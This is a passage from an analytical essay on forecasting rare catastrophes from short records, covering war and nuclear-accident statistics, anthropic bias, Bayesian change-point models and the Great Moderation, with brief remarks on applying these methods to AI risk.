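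Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes wars grow in proportion to it, as though doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall. Spagat and colleagues reply that the raw number and the rate per person are both useful, as they are for murder. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many murders as El Salvador, but its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high. The rate per person is the right figure for someone asking about their own chance of dying in a war, while the number per year is right for someone asking how often the world will have to deal with a huge war.

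Dividing by the number of pairs of countries has a stronger effect, because pairs multiply much faster than countries. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs and 200 form 19,900, most of which have neither the means nor a reason to fight. According to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, Braumoeller found essentially no change in the use of force over 200 years once he accounted for which countries were powerful enough and close enough to fight each other. So the same history can show a rise in conflict until the end of the Cold War, a long decline, or no trend, depending on the measure of exposure.

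### Gaps in the early record

If early events are missing, the past looks safer than it was. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes early wars only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Spagat and colleagues point out that it therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed tens of millions of people, many of them outside battle.

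These omissions reverse the comparison between centuries. Wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950 on the Correlates of War list, but nearly twice as often on the Project Mars list. Clauset may have found a constant rate partly because his list misses many early wars, although he chose to study only wars between states and did not claim to cover every kind.

Cirillo and Taleb argue that most conflicts missing from the historical record are small, since historians are unlikely to have overlooked a war that killed a million people in Europe, Asia or Africa. Their results held up even when they assumed that a third of the events were missing. Inaccurate death tolls are harder to deal with. Historians put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at about 13 million, but Cirillo and Taleb say the true figure could be a tenth of that. The recorded population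 may have fallen partly because there were fewer tax collectors left to count it.

Early historians also grouped events differently. The "Mongolian Invasions" combine many campaigns over more than a century, which makes medieval wars look fewer and larger. In some analyses, Cirillo and Taleb split conflicts every 25 years, which reduces the problem, though they acknowledge that 25 years is arbitrary.

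### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents are better suited to this kind of test than great wars, because they happen more often and the number of operating reactors is a natural measure of exposure.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts civil nuclear incidents per calendar year. The rate was 0.55 a year from 1957 until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, then 3.6 a year until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and slightly more than two a year afterward. The number of reactors grew rapidly until about 1990, so more incidents did not necessarily mean that each reactor was less safe.

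Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, allowed for this growth. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. For their main analysis, they counted only accidents costing at least $20 million, since reports of smaller ones are less complete. They divided the count by the number of reactors operating each year, then fitted a Poisson model in which the rate could rise or fall over time.

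The accident rate per reactor fell substantially from the 1970s on. A model with separate trends before and after Chernobyl fit better than a single trend, and the rate has not declined significantly since Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues put the rate in 2014 at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year among the 388 reactors then operating.

The severity of accidents changed at a different time and in a more worrying way. The median cost of an accident above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the most expensive accidents became much more extreme. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan accounts for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not the largest ones. They also think operators began reporting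 more small accidents around then, which would by itself lower the median.

Nuclear accidents have become steadily fewer and typically less costly, but the record is again too short to show whether the same is true of the rare ones that do most of the damage. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette then expanded the data to 216 events and, in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, estimated a 50 percent chance every 60 to 150 years. Even that range depends on extrapolating from smaller accidents, because only Chernobyl and Fukushima were on anything like this scale.

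### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some disasters are missing from the record because they destroyed the records or the people who would have kept them. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody can find it in their own past. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

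Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and over some period a catastrophe strikes half of them, killing everyone on nine out of ten of those. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 500 were never struck and 50 were struck but had survivors. Only 9 percent of the surviving populations find a catastrophe in their past, although the true chance of one was 50 percent.

Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that this biases estimates of risk. The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find no catastrophe in their past and want to know whether the chance of one was 50 percent or 1 percent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would have had a 90 percent chance of killing them all. If they take their survival for granted, the chance of a clean record was 91 percent under the first hypothesis and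 99.9 percent under the second, so the record barely helps them choose between the two. If they count survival as evidence, the chance of surviving with a clean record was 50 percent under the first and 99 percent under the second. That favors the lower risk by about two to one, as it would with an ordinary accident record.

The dispute hardly matters for catastrophes that most populations survive. If only one in 100 of the planets struck had lost all its inhabitants, 49.7 percent of the planets still inhabited would have a catastrophe in their past, very close to the true chance of 50 percent. Steinhardt's count of events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity is therefore little affected, although records of some early disasters may have been lost along with the societies they destroyed.

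The dispute matters much more for claims based on the absence of extinction. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three would limit the chance of natural extinction to about 1 in 100,000 a year. If survival does not count as evidence, that limit is unjustified, because anyone alive to calculate it would get the same result however dangerous the past had been. Even if the limit is sound, it applies only to dangers present for most of those 300,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes, not to nuclear weapons or AI.

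## Bayesian inference and the prior probability of a break

When catastrophes are this rare, classical tests will usually find no change in their rate, whether or not there has been one. Bayesian inference still produces an answer, because the analyst starts with a probability that a break has occurred and revises it as data arrive. The starting probability hardly matters if the record contains many events, but if there are none, the answer is often close to the starting probability.

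### The change-point model

Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a prior break probability, spreads it over the possible break dates, and decides how probable different event rates are before and after the break. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds of a break = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability of a break divided by the probability of no break, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if a break has occurred divided by their probability if one has not.

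Suppose a record of *T* years has *a* events in its first *k* years and *b* events in the rest. If the rate was λ₀ up to year *k* and λ₁ afterward, the Poisson model makes the probability of this record proportional to

λ₀^*a* × e^(−λ₀*k*) × λ₁^*b* × e^(−λ₁(*T* − *k*)).

The analyst doesn't know the date or the rates, so they average this expression over all the possibilities, weighting each by its prior probability. Dividing the result by the corresponding average for a single unchanging rate gives the likelihood ratio. Averaging penalizes the more flexible model, because most combinations of a date and two rates fit any given record badly.

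### British coal mines

The standard example is a list of 191 explosions in British coal mines between March 1851 and March 1962, each of which killed ten or more men. In 1986 Akman and Raftery published a classical and a Bayesian treatment of this kind of record. The classical one is *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*. Achcar, Loibel and Andrade, in *Interfailure Data with Constant Hazard Function in the Presence of Change-Points*, credit the same pair with introducing the Bayesian one.

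There were 127 explosions in the 41 years through 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the next 71 years, or 0.9 a year. If someone had named that date and those two rates in advance, the data would be about 1.6 quadrillion times as probable with the break as with a constant rate. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, averaged over all possible dates and rates instead. Their figures still imply a likelihood ratio of about 6 trillion, so someone who initially gave a break one chance in a million would end up about six million to one in favor of it.

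The prior on the rates matters just as little here. Koop and Potter used a gamma distribution, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary year with two explosions to each regime. This changes the estimated rates only from 3.10 to 3.07 and from 0.90 to 0.92. With the same prior, four years without any explosions would give an estimate of 0.4 a year, entirely because of the imaginary explosions.

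The number of times the rate changed is less clear. Koop and Potter found that the data supported one break and two breaks about equally. Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022) found that four breaks fit best, in 1892, 1897, 1930 and 1948, with five almost as good. The first came about four years after the Coal Mines Regulation Act, which covered ventilation and the underground storage of explosives, among other things, took effect in January 1888. Mines may have needed a few years to adapt, but the list of explosions isn't enough to tell whether the act caused the fall.

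Even with 191 events, a careless prior can distort the forecast. In a popular model by the statistician Siddhartha Chib, each regime has some chance of ending every year, but the user must specify how many breaks the record contains. Any breaks that have not occurred by near the end of the record must therefore fall there. Koop and Potter calculated that, with one break and Chib's own settings, this places 76 percent of the prior probability on the last possible year. When they averaged over models with one and two breaks, Chib's prior gave a more than one in three chance of two or more disasters in the following year, while priors that spread probability more evenly across the possible break dates gave about one in five.

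### Updating as data arrive

The coal analysis covers a finished record, but a forecaster needs to know whether a break has happened recently. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes how to update the probability of a recent break with each new observation.

The method tracks the run length, the time since the last break. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible run length. When a new observation arrives, they multiply each probability by how well the data from that run predicted the observation, then split each result. A share *H*, the hazard rate, goes to the possibility that a break has just occurred, which resets the run length to zero. The remaining share, 1 − *H*, goes to the possibility that the run has continued and is one step longer. The forecaster then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The next forecast is the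 average of the forecasts from all the run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

The hazard rate, *H*, is the prior probability of a break in each period. For the coal explosions, Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 1,000 weeks between breaks, so *H* was 0.1 percent a week. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher hazard rate makes Adams and MacKay's method more sensitive. *BLAST* (2025) builds on the method to find changes in sequences of images.

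A simplified version with one possible break shows how much the hazard rate matters. Suppose an analyst knows that the old rate of explosions was 3.1 a year and suspects that it may fall to 0.9. Each year with exactly one explosion is 2.6 times as probable under the new rate as under the old one. If several such years occur in a row, the probability that the break has happened rises as follows.

| Years with one explosion each | Hazard rate of 5% a year | Hazard rate of 0.5% a year |
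|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 34% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% |
| 4 | 82% | 28% |
| 5 | 93% | 50% |

A tenfold difference in the prior delays the analyst by two or three years. That is tolerable when every year brings useful evidence.

### Four quiet years

Suppose a catastrophe has a baseline risk of 0.1 percent a year, and a break would raise the risk to 2 percent. Four years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 0.999⁴, or 99.6 percent, if nothing had changed, and 0.98⁴, or 92.2 percent, if the break happened at the start of the four years. The likelihood ratio of a break to no break is 0.926, so the four years without a catastrophe are slight evidence against a break.

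Someone who started with a 10 percent probability of a break, or odds of 0.111, now has odds of 0.103 and a probability of 9.3 percent. Their estimate of the annual risk is 0.093 × 2% + 0.907 × 0.1%, or about 0.28 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent is now at 48 percent and estimates the annual risk at 1.0 percent. Both have seen the same record and made no mistakes, but the second estimate is nearly four times the first. The second person's probability would take 114 quiet years to fall to 10 percent.

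One catastrophe in the fifth year would be 20 times as probable with the break as without it.

| Prior break probability | After four quiet years | Annual risk | After a catastrophe in year 5 | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.12% | 16% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 0.28% | 67% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 48% | 1.0% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 89% | 1.8% | 99% | 2.0% |

After the catastrophe, the people who started at 10 and 50 percent differ by less than half, and both now think a break more likely than not. Someone who started at 1 percent still doubts it. A single catastrophe can therefore settle much of the disagreement among people with moderate priors, but it would be better to find less destructive observations with large likelihood ratios.

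### Breaks that have not happened yet

These calculations estimate only the probability that a break has already occurred. A forecast for the next 25 years also has to allow for later breaks, which may matter more to someone who thinks that today's AI systems are harmless but future ones may not be.

Suppose the person who assigns a 9.3 percent probability to the break having already happened also thinks that, if it hasn't, it has a 3 percent chance of happening each year. In 25 years, the probability that it has happened will be 58 percent, and the expected risk in that year will be 1.2 percent, more than four times today's 0.28 percent. Most of the long-term risk in this example comes from the annual chance of a break, and four quiet years provide no information about that chance.

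To forecast through a future break, economists need to estimate how often breaks happen and what the new regime might look like, and they have developed models that do this from past breaks. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, assume that the parameters of every regime come from a common "meta distribution", which they estimate from past regimes. Under this assumption, a new regime is as likely to resemble one from the distant past as the latest one.

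They found six breaks when they applied the model to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997. Six in 606 months is about 1 percent a month, which would make the chance of at least one more within five years about 45 percent. Their forecasts for 1998 to 2002 had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for an ordinary equation fitted to the full record and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. This is weaker support than 60 monthly forecasts might suggest, because all of them started from December 1997. Interest rates also fell sharply near the end of the period, when a new break may have occurred, and that would favor any model that allowed for breaks.

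Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, center each new regime's parameters on those of the previous regime, so the latest regime has the most influence on the forecast. They also allow breaks after the end of the record, so the model does not have to fit a fixed number of breaks within it. With this model, they found about 40 regimes in the volatility of American economic growth from 1947 to 2004, whereas a model with a single break always has two. Frequent small changes or one large change can describe the same decline in volatility, so the number of past breaks counted depends partly on the model.

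*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared these approaches and several others on 60 American economic series from 1959 to 2011. About three-quarters of the series had at least one break, but no model was consistently best.

The ranking also depended on the measure of accuracy. By the typical size of the error, a model with breaks was best for 85 percent of the quarterly series when forecasting one quarter ahead, but its average advantage over the best model without breaks was only 1.3 percent and not statistically significant. By the probability assigned to what happened, models without breaks were best for about 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all of the monthly ones. Many of the best of these were simply equations re-estimated on the last few years of data.

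The second measure is more relevant to catastrophes because a catastrophe forecast is a probability. Re-estimating on recent data is one way to adapt to breaks, but a short record of catastrophes contains almost no recent data. Bauwens and colleagues used the same settings for every series but recommend designing a model for each case.

### Where a prior could come from

One source for the prior probability of a break is how often other series have broken. If breaks arrive at a constant rate and three-quarters of series have at least one in 53 years, the chance of a break in any four years is about 10 percent. But these series are closely related, and many of them broke around 1983 or 2008, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent cases. The count also depends on whether the data are monthly or quarterly. Bauwens and colleagues found breaks in the monthly versions of three series but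 none in the quarterly versions. Counting only breaks large enough to matter for forecasts, as Boot and Pick did, would lower the four-year chance to about 4 percent.

A second source is the history of economic growth, which covers much larger changes. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a series of growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate, to estimates of world output over the last two million years. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three modes.

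| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

(The last date is so late because the model treats the shift to industry as very gradual. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.)

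In each new growth mode, the economy grew more than 100 times as fast as in the one before. If that happened again, world output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson thought another transition within a century was likely if the pattern continued, and he mentioned predictions that computers would replace most human labor.

Two transitions are a very small sample, and most of the data are reconstructions. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as the earlier two modes, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of matching the modes gave dates from 2067 to 2120. He also refitted his models using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model placed the shift to industry 40 years too late. A rival model with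 four modes predicted 35-fold growth.

Other economists divide the history of growth differently. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that the data favor this model even for someone who initially thought it unlikely. A forecaster counting how often growth changes pace will get a different number from productivity than from world output.

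Converting all these records to the chance of a break in four years gives the following.

| Record | Breaks | Chance in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 US economic series (Bauwens and colleagues) | At least one in three-quarters of series over 53 years | 10% |
| 130 US economic series (Boot and Pick) | One that matters for forecasts in 10% of ten-year windows | 4% |
| Productivity (Philippon) | 3 since 1650 | 3% |
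| World output, per doubling (Hanson) | 2 in about 26 doublings | 2% |
| World output, per calendar year (Hanson) | 2 in 2 million years | 0.0004% |

The first four figures are fairly close together, but they describe very different kinds of break, and none is a break in the rate of catastrophe. The last two use the same history but differ by a factor of about 5,000, only because one measures time in doublings and the other in years. Steinhardt raised the same question of how to measure time about the catastrophe record.

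The third source is knowledge of the mechanism that would cause a break. A mining engineer who read the new act in 1888 could have given a change in the accident rate a much higher probability than the average frequency of breaks suggests. Pesaran and colleagues mention a formal version, in which the probability of a break varies with measures of institutional uncertainty or the likelihood of an oil price shock. Steinhardt used the same kind of reasoning to add the ten percentage points for AI.

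Mechanism is the most relevant source for AI and the hardest to check. An engineer can compare a safety law with earlier ones, but there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to compare. A forecaster can at least start from a frequency like those in the table and explain each adjustment. They also need to avoid using the same evidence twice. If they raise the prior because AI has improved quickly, they cannot then count that improvement as new evidence of a break.

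### The rate after the break

All the quiet-years figures assumed that a break would raise the risk to 2 percent a year. Critics can fairly object that this number is as hard to defend as the prior probability of a break and affects the answer just as much.

| Annual risk if a break has occurred | Estimated risk, 10% prior | Estimated risk, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 2% | 0.28% | 1.0% |
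| 10% | 0.78% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 0.45% | 3.0% |

(All of these estimates are for the year after four quiet years.)

The highest estimate is nearly 30 times the lowest. The estimates fall again in the last row because four quiet years are good evidence against a risk of 50 percent a year, so the data limit the most extreme views. The estimate also depends on the direction of the break. If someone with a 50 percent prior on a break thinks it is equally likely to raise the risk to 2 percent or lower it to almost nothing, their estimate drops from 1.0 to about 0.5 percent.

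One reply is to publish the whole range instead of a single number, so that readers can see which assumptions matter. Economists do this routinely. Bauwens and colleagues repeated their comparison with looser and tighter priors and found that the typical size of the errors changed little. But in one version of Koop and Potter's model, a change of prior worsened the average score for assigned probabilities by 13 percent. The economists' ranges are narrow mainly because their series contain hundreds of observations. For catastrophes, a range from 0.14 to 4.0 percent may be too wide to settle a policy, but people can still use it to see which assumption they disagree about.

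A second reply is to treat the new rate as uncertain and revise it as data arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives the rate after a break an exponential distribution with an average of 2 percent a year, which makes low rates the most likely but leaves high ones possible. After four quiet years, the average falls to 1.9 percent. After a catastrophe in the fifth year, it rises to 3.6 percent. One event would raise the estimated size of the break as well as its probability. The forecaster still has to choose the initial average of 2 percent.

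A hierarchical prior lets a forecaster estimate that choice from earlier regimes, as Pesaran and colleagues did with their meta distribution. Even with seven interest-rate regimes, they had to set one prior carefully, because making it too tight forced all the regimes to look alike. A catastrophe record with a single known regime contains no information about how much regimes differ.

A forecaster could get that information from other technologies. The rate of coal-mine explosions fell by a factor of about 3.4. Civil nuclear incidents per year rose by a factor of about 6.5 after Three Mile Island, partly because there were more reactors. Both changes are much smaller than the twentyfold rise in the quiet-years example, which is some reason to give moderate increases more weight. But two records are far too few to estimate a distribution, and both come from industries where accidents were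 common enough for people to learn from them.

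## The Great Moderation: a real break and a mistaken conclusion

The volatility of American growth fell around 1984, a change known as the Great Moderation. Most economists came to regard it as a structural break, and some also concluded that severe recessions had become unlikely. The worst recession since World War II began at the end of 2007.

### Finding the break

Economists took years to notice the change. The earliest analysis that Stock and Watson knew of when they wrote *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2003) was an unpublished 1990 memo by two Federal Reserve economists. The first published papers appeared almost a decade later. One of them, *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?* (Kim and Nelson, 1999), used a Bayesian model in which the economy switches between recession and expansion, with a break at an unknown date. The most probable date was the first quarter of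 1984. Kim and Nelson found that random shocks had become smaller, but that a narrower gap between growth in booms and growth in recessions mattered at least as much.

McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, found the same date with a different method. They predicted each quarter's growth between 1953 and mid-1997 from the previous quarter's growth and measured the errors. If errors follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so multiplying each absolute error by √(π/2), or about 1.25, gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation in that quarter. They then tested these estimates for a break using a sup-Wald test.

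The variance of the errors fell from 1.20 before 1984 to 0.26 afterward, while average growth and the link between one quarter's growth and the next showed no significant change. The break also affected other models. McConnell and Perez Quiros fitted a model for identifying recessions to the whole record, and it missed the mild recession of 1990–91 because the dip was small compared with the swings of earlier decades. The model identified that recession when they fitted it only to data from 1984 on.

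Stock and Watson tested 168 economic series and found a significant break in variance between 1983 and 1985 in about 40 percent of them. In the working-paper version, Stock and Watson (2002) reported that the standard deviation of annual GDP growth fell from 2.7 percentage points in 1960–83 to 1.6 in 1984–2001. Their 67 percent confidence interval for the date of the break ran from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985.

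Blanchard and Simon (2001) saw a steady decline in volatility since at least the 1950s, interrupted by the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s. Stock and Watson thought a sharp break fit the data better, particularly for housing and durable goods such as cars.

### Policy, structure or luck

In *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the Federal Reserve and later its chairman, sorted the explanations for the calm into better policy, changes in the structure of the economy, and good luck. He pointed out that they have different implications for the future, since if the economy had only been lucky, there was "no particular reason" to expect the calm to last.

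Bernanke thought monetary policy deserved more credit for the Great Moderation than most researchers gave it. The volatility of output and inflation rose together in the 1970s and fell together after about 1984. In the 1970s officials aimed for unrealistically low unemployment and blamed inflation on unions and oil producers. They let inflation build up, then tightened policy sharply, and both steps made the economy less stable.

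But in a later conference paper, Stock and Watson simulated the post-1984 economy under pre-1979 policy. Inflation was clearly worse, but output was hardly more volatile. Bernanke replied with a version of the Lucas critique. Economists measure a shock as whatever their equations can't explain, and policy can affect that unexplained part. If companies trust the central bank to control inflation, they pass on less of a rise in oil prices, so the same rise looks like a smaller shock. Researchers could therefore mistake good policy for good luck, though Bernanke acknowledged that several of the mechanisms he proposed had hardly been tested.

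McConnell and Perez Quiros traced the break to the production of durable goods. When they rebuilt the GDP series with durables as volatile as before 1984, the break disappeared. Sales of durables had not become steadier, so they looked to inventories, which had become a smaller part of durable goods output. Companies with better control of their stocks have less need to halt production when goods pile up. The continued volatility of sales counts against the policy explanation, because steadier interest rates should have steadied sales as well as production. Stock and Watson replied that changes in inventory management did not match the timing and size of the break.

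"Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?" attributed the fall in volatility mostly to luck. It attributed 10 to 25 percent of the fall to better policy, 20 to 30 percent to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and 40 to 60 percent to "unknown forms of good luck". The last category is the unexplained part of the fall, and calling it luck assumes that it has no undiscovered cause. Bernanke doubted that the world had become so much calmer, given continued tension in the Middle East and the financial crises of the 1990s.

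The evidence for a break was therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one cause. In 2017, Marginal Revolution's *The Great Moderation Never Ended* still found no solid explanation.

### What Bernanke and Lucas expected

Bernanke noted that recessions had become "less frequent and less severe", with two mild ones since 1984 compared with four in the previous 15 years, two of them deep. He was optimistic because he trusted central bankers to remember the lessons of the 1970s. But he thought luck explained part of the improvement, called the debate over the causes "very much open", and acknowledged that if luck was the main cause, the volatility of the 1970s could return.

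Robert Lucas went further. Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003, said the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes". He based this on the whole postwar period, not on the break in 1984. He also asked how much consumption a typical household would give up to be rid of all fluctuations around the trend. In his model the answer is

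½ × γ × σ²,

where γ measures how much people dislike risk and σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend, in logarithms. With γ equal to 1 and the σ of 0.032 that he found for 1947–2001, the answer is about 0.0005, or a twentieth of 1 percent of consumption. After considering several objections, Lucas still thought that better management of the business cycle could bring only tiny gains.

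His estimate assumed that postwar unemployment insurance was in place, and he said the cost of the 1930s depression would be far higher. He also credited past economic policy with some of the stability, so he was not recommending that governments abandon such policy.

### What 2008 refuted

Part of the optimists' reasoning was sound. If average growth stays the same and its spread shrinks, output falls less often. *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation* (Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2014) gives a standard deviation of quarterly growth of 1.12 percentage points before the break and 0.50 from then until the end of 2007. If growth followed a bell curve with an average of 0.75 percent a quarter, output would fall in 25 percent of quarters in the first period and 7 percent in the second. McConnell and Perez Quiros had counted declines in 22 percent of quarters before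 1984 and about 7 percent from then to 1997.

They then advised policymakers that extreme movements in output were now much less likely. This was true of movements that had been common before 1984, but the data provided little evidence about larger ones. In the last quarter of 2008, output fell by a little over 2 percent, more than five standard deviations below the average of the calm years. A bell curve with the spread of those years would produce such a quarter less than once in a million years. Growth has never followed a bell curve that closely, and Gadea-Rivas and colleagues note that very large movements are more common than such a curve would predict.

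The crisis therefore refuted the belief that recessions would stay mild, but not the claim that they had become less frequent, since the United States had only three between 1984 and 2009. Lucas could also say that his claim concerned depressions, and unemployment in this recession peaked at about 10 percent, compared with roughly 25 percent in the 1930s, but he did not rely on that defense at the time. In an email to Time during the crisis, he said he was surprised by its extent and would have written the address differently if he had foreseen it. He still saw a good chance of avoiding a major recession.

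### The peso problem

Economists call the mistake of judging a rare danger from a sample in which it did not occur the "peso problem". From 1954 to 1976, Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. During that time, people earned more interest on pesos than on dollars and lost nothing on the exchange rate. An economist with data up to 1975 might have concluded that investors were irrationally afraid of the peso. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value.

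If investors saw a 5 percent chance each year of a 40 percent fall in the exchange rate, they would have demanded about 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. The chance of 22 years without a fall would still have been 32 percent, so the calm record was compatible with a substantial danger. The interest rate contained more information about that danger than the exchange rate did.

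Lucas's estimate has the same weakness. Suppose the United States suffers a depression once every 200 years on average, and each one cuts consumption by 25 percent for four years. The 55 years he used would then have a 76 percent chance of containing none. Yet in his model, with γ equal to 1, preventing such depressions would be worth about 0.6 percent of consumption, more than ten times his estimate for eliminating all fluctuations. The small fluctuations in his postwar sample therefore could not establish that the risk of a depression had gone.

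A record long enough to measure ordinary volatility can be too short to measure the rate of severe crises. The 24 years from 1984 to 2007 contain 96 quarters, enough to estimate the standard deviation of growth to within about 14 percent if quarterly growth rates are independent and follow a bell curve. The same years contain no severe crises, which, by the rule of three, excludes only a rate above one crisis every eight years.

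### Minsky and the danger of calm

In the peso example, the danger is present all along but does not show up in the sample. The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that a long calm can itself increase the danger. After a crisis, lenders insist that borrowers have enough income to repay both interest and principal. As the good years continue, they accept borrowers who can pay only the interest and must keep renewing the loan, and eventually borrowers who can pay only if the price of what they bought keeps rising. A modest fall in prices can then bankrupt many of these borrowers at once.

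A bank can end up in this position by following a rule that looks sensible, such as always keeping enough of its own money, or capital, to absorb a loss three times as large as the typical yearly swing in the value of its assets.

| | Before the calm | During the calm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly swing in asset values | 4% | 2% |
| Capital per $100 of assets | $12 | $6 |
| Capital left after an 8% fall in assets | $4 | None, and $2 of losses unpaid |

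By its own measure, the bank is no more careless than before. But if the 8 percent fall is still as likely as it was, the calm has turned a loss the bank could have survived into one that would bankrupt it.

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues summarize several similar accounts of 2008, in which overconfidence during the moderation led to heavy borrowing and left the economy exposed to small falls in asset prices. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution described the idea as plausible but called for economists to identify which financial innovations had reduced volatility and which had increased it. One crisis after one long calm can't establish Minsky's argument, because the growth data would look the same if the calm had not caused the crisis. Figures on debt and bank capital are a better test because they can show the danger building up before output falls.

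### Did the moderation survive?

After 2008 many economists declared the Great Moderation over. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues tested this with data to the end of 2013 and found only one break in volatility, in 1984. The standard deviation of growth from 2008 to 2013 was 0.80, higher than in the calm years but well below the 1.12 of the period before 1984. Because break tests work poorly near the end of a record, the researchers also moved the crisis and recovery to earlier dates within the calm period. In most cases, the tests still found no additional break.

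This evidence is weaker than it appears. When the researchers extended the record with five simulated years of growth like that before 1984, the tests still found only the 1984 break in roughly 70 to 77 percent of the simulations. The tests needed six to eight such years to detect that the moderation had ended, so in 2013 they would probably have missed a return to the old volatility. The published version, *Great Moderation and Great Recession* (Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2018), still found volatility subdued. *The Great Moderation in historical perspective* (Gadea Rivas, Gómez Loscos and Pérez Quirós, 2020) used a record covering a century and a half and found breaks at the end of World War II and in the mid-1980s.

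In some of their simulations, a recession as deep as those before 1984 occurred every five years on average, and the tests still indicated that the moderation had continued. In the actual data, growth during the 2007–09 recession was statistically indistinguishable from growth in the recessions before 1984 (p = 0.61). They concluded that only expansions had become steadier, partly because the economy no longer rebounded quickly after recessions. In the first year of a recovery, output grew by an average of 1.63 percent a quarter before 1984, but by only 0.61 percent in the recoveries between then and 2007.

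Since the pandemic, whether the Great Moderation lasted depends heavily on two quarters. American output fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 8 percent in the third. Adding two such quarters to 40 years of quarterly growth raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 1.0, almost the level before 1984. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) estimates that the pandemic was one of the largest peaks in American output volatility, along with the end of World War I, the Great Depression and World War II. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that separates brief jumps in volatility from lasting changes, to keep such quarters from distorting forecasts.

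By that distinction, the jump was mostly brief. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, found that the economy's unusual dynamics had largely disappeared by late 2022 and that its behavior seemed to have returned to normal. Benigno and colleagues (2025) define the Great Moderation more broadly, as a period of strong growth, moderate inflation and financial stability in industrialized countries, and conclude instead that it appears to have ended with the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Inflation surged after the pandemic, so the moderation they describe could have ended even if American growth is as steady as before.

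Confidence in the policy explanation has also survived in a modest form. In October 2026, Clark Center Forum's *Keeping Things Steady* described a "reasonably broad consensus" that independent central banks with inflation targets have a large role in managing the business cycle. That consensus does not establish how much central banks contributed to the break in 1984 or how often severe crises will occur.

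Before 2008, some economists mistakenly treated steady growth as evidence that a severe crisis was unlikely. Afterward, some made the reverse mistake and treated the crisis as evidence that steady growth was over. People on either side of the argument about AI could make similar mistakes. A well-documented fall in everyday AI accidents would not establish that a catastrophe had become less likely, nor does a well-documented acceleration in AI capability establish that one has become more likely.

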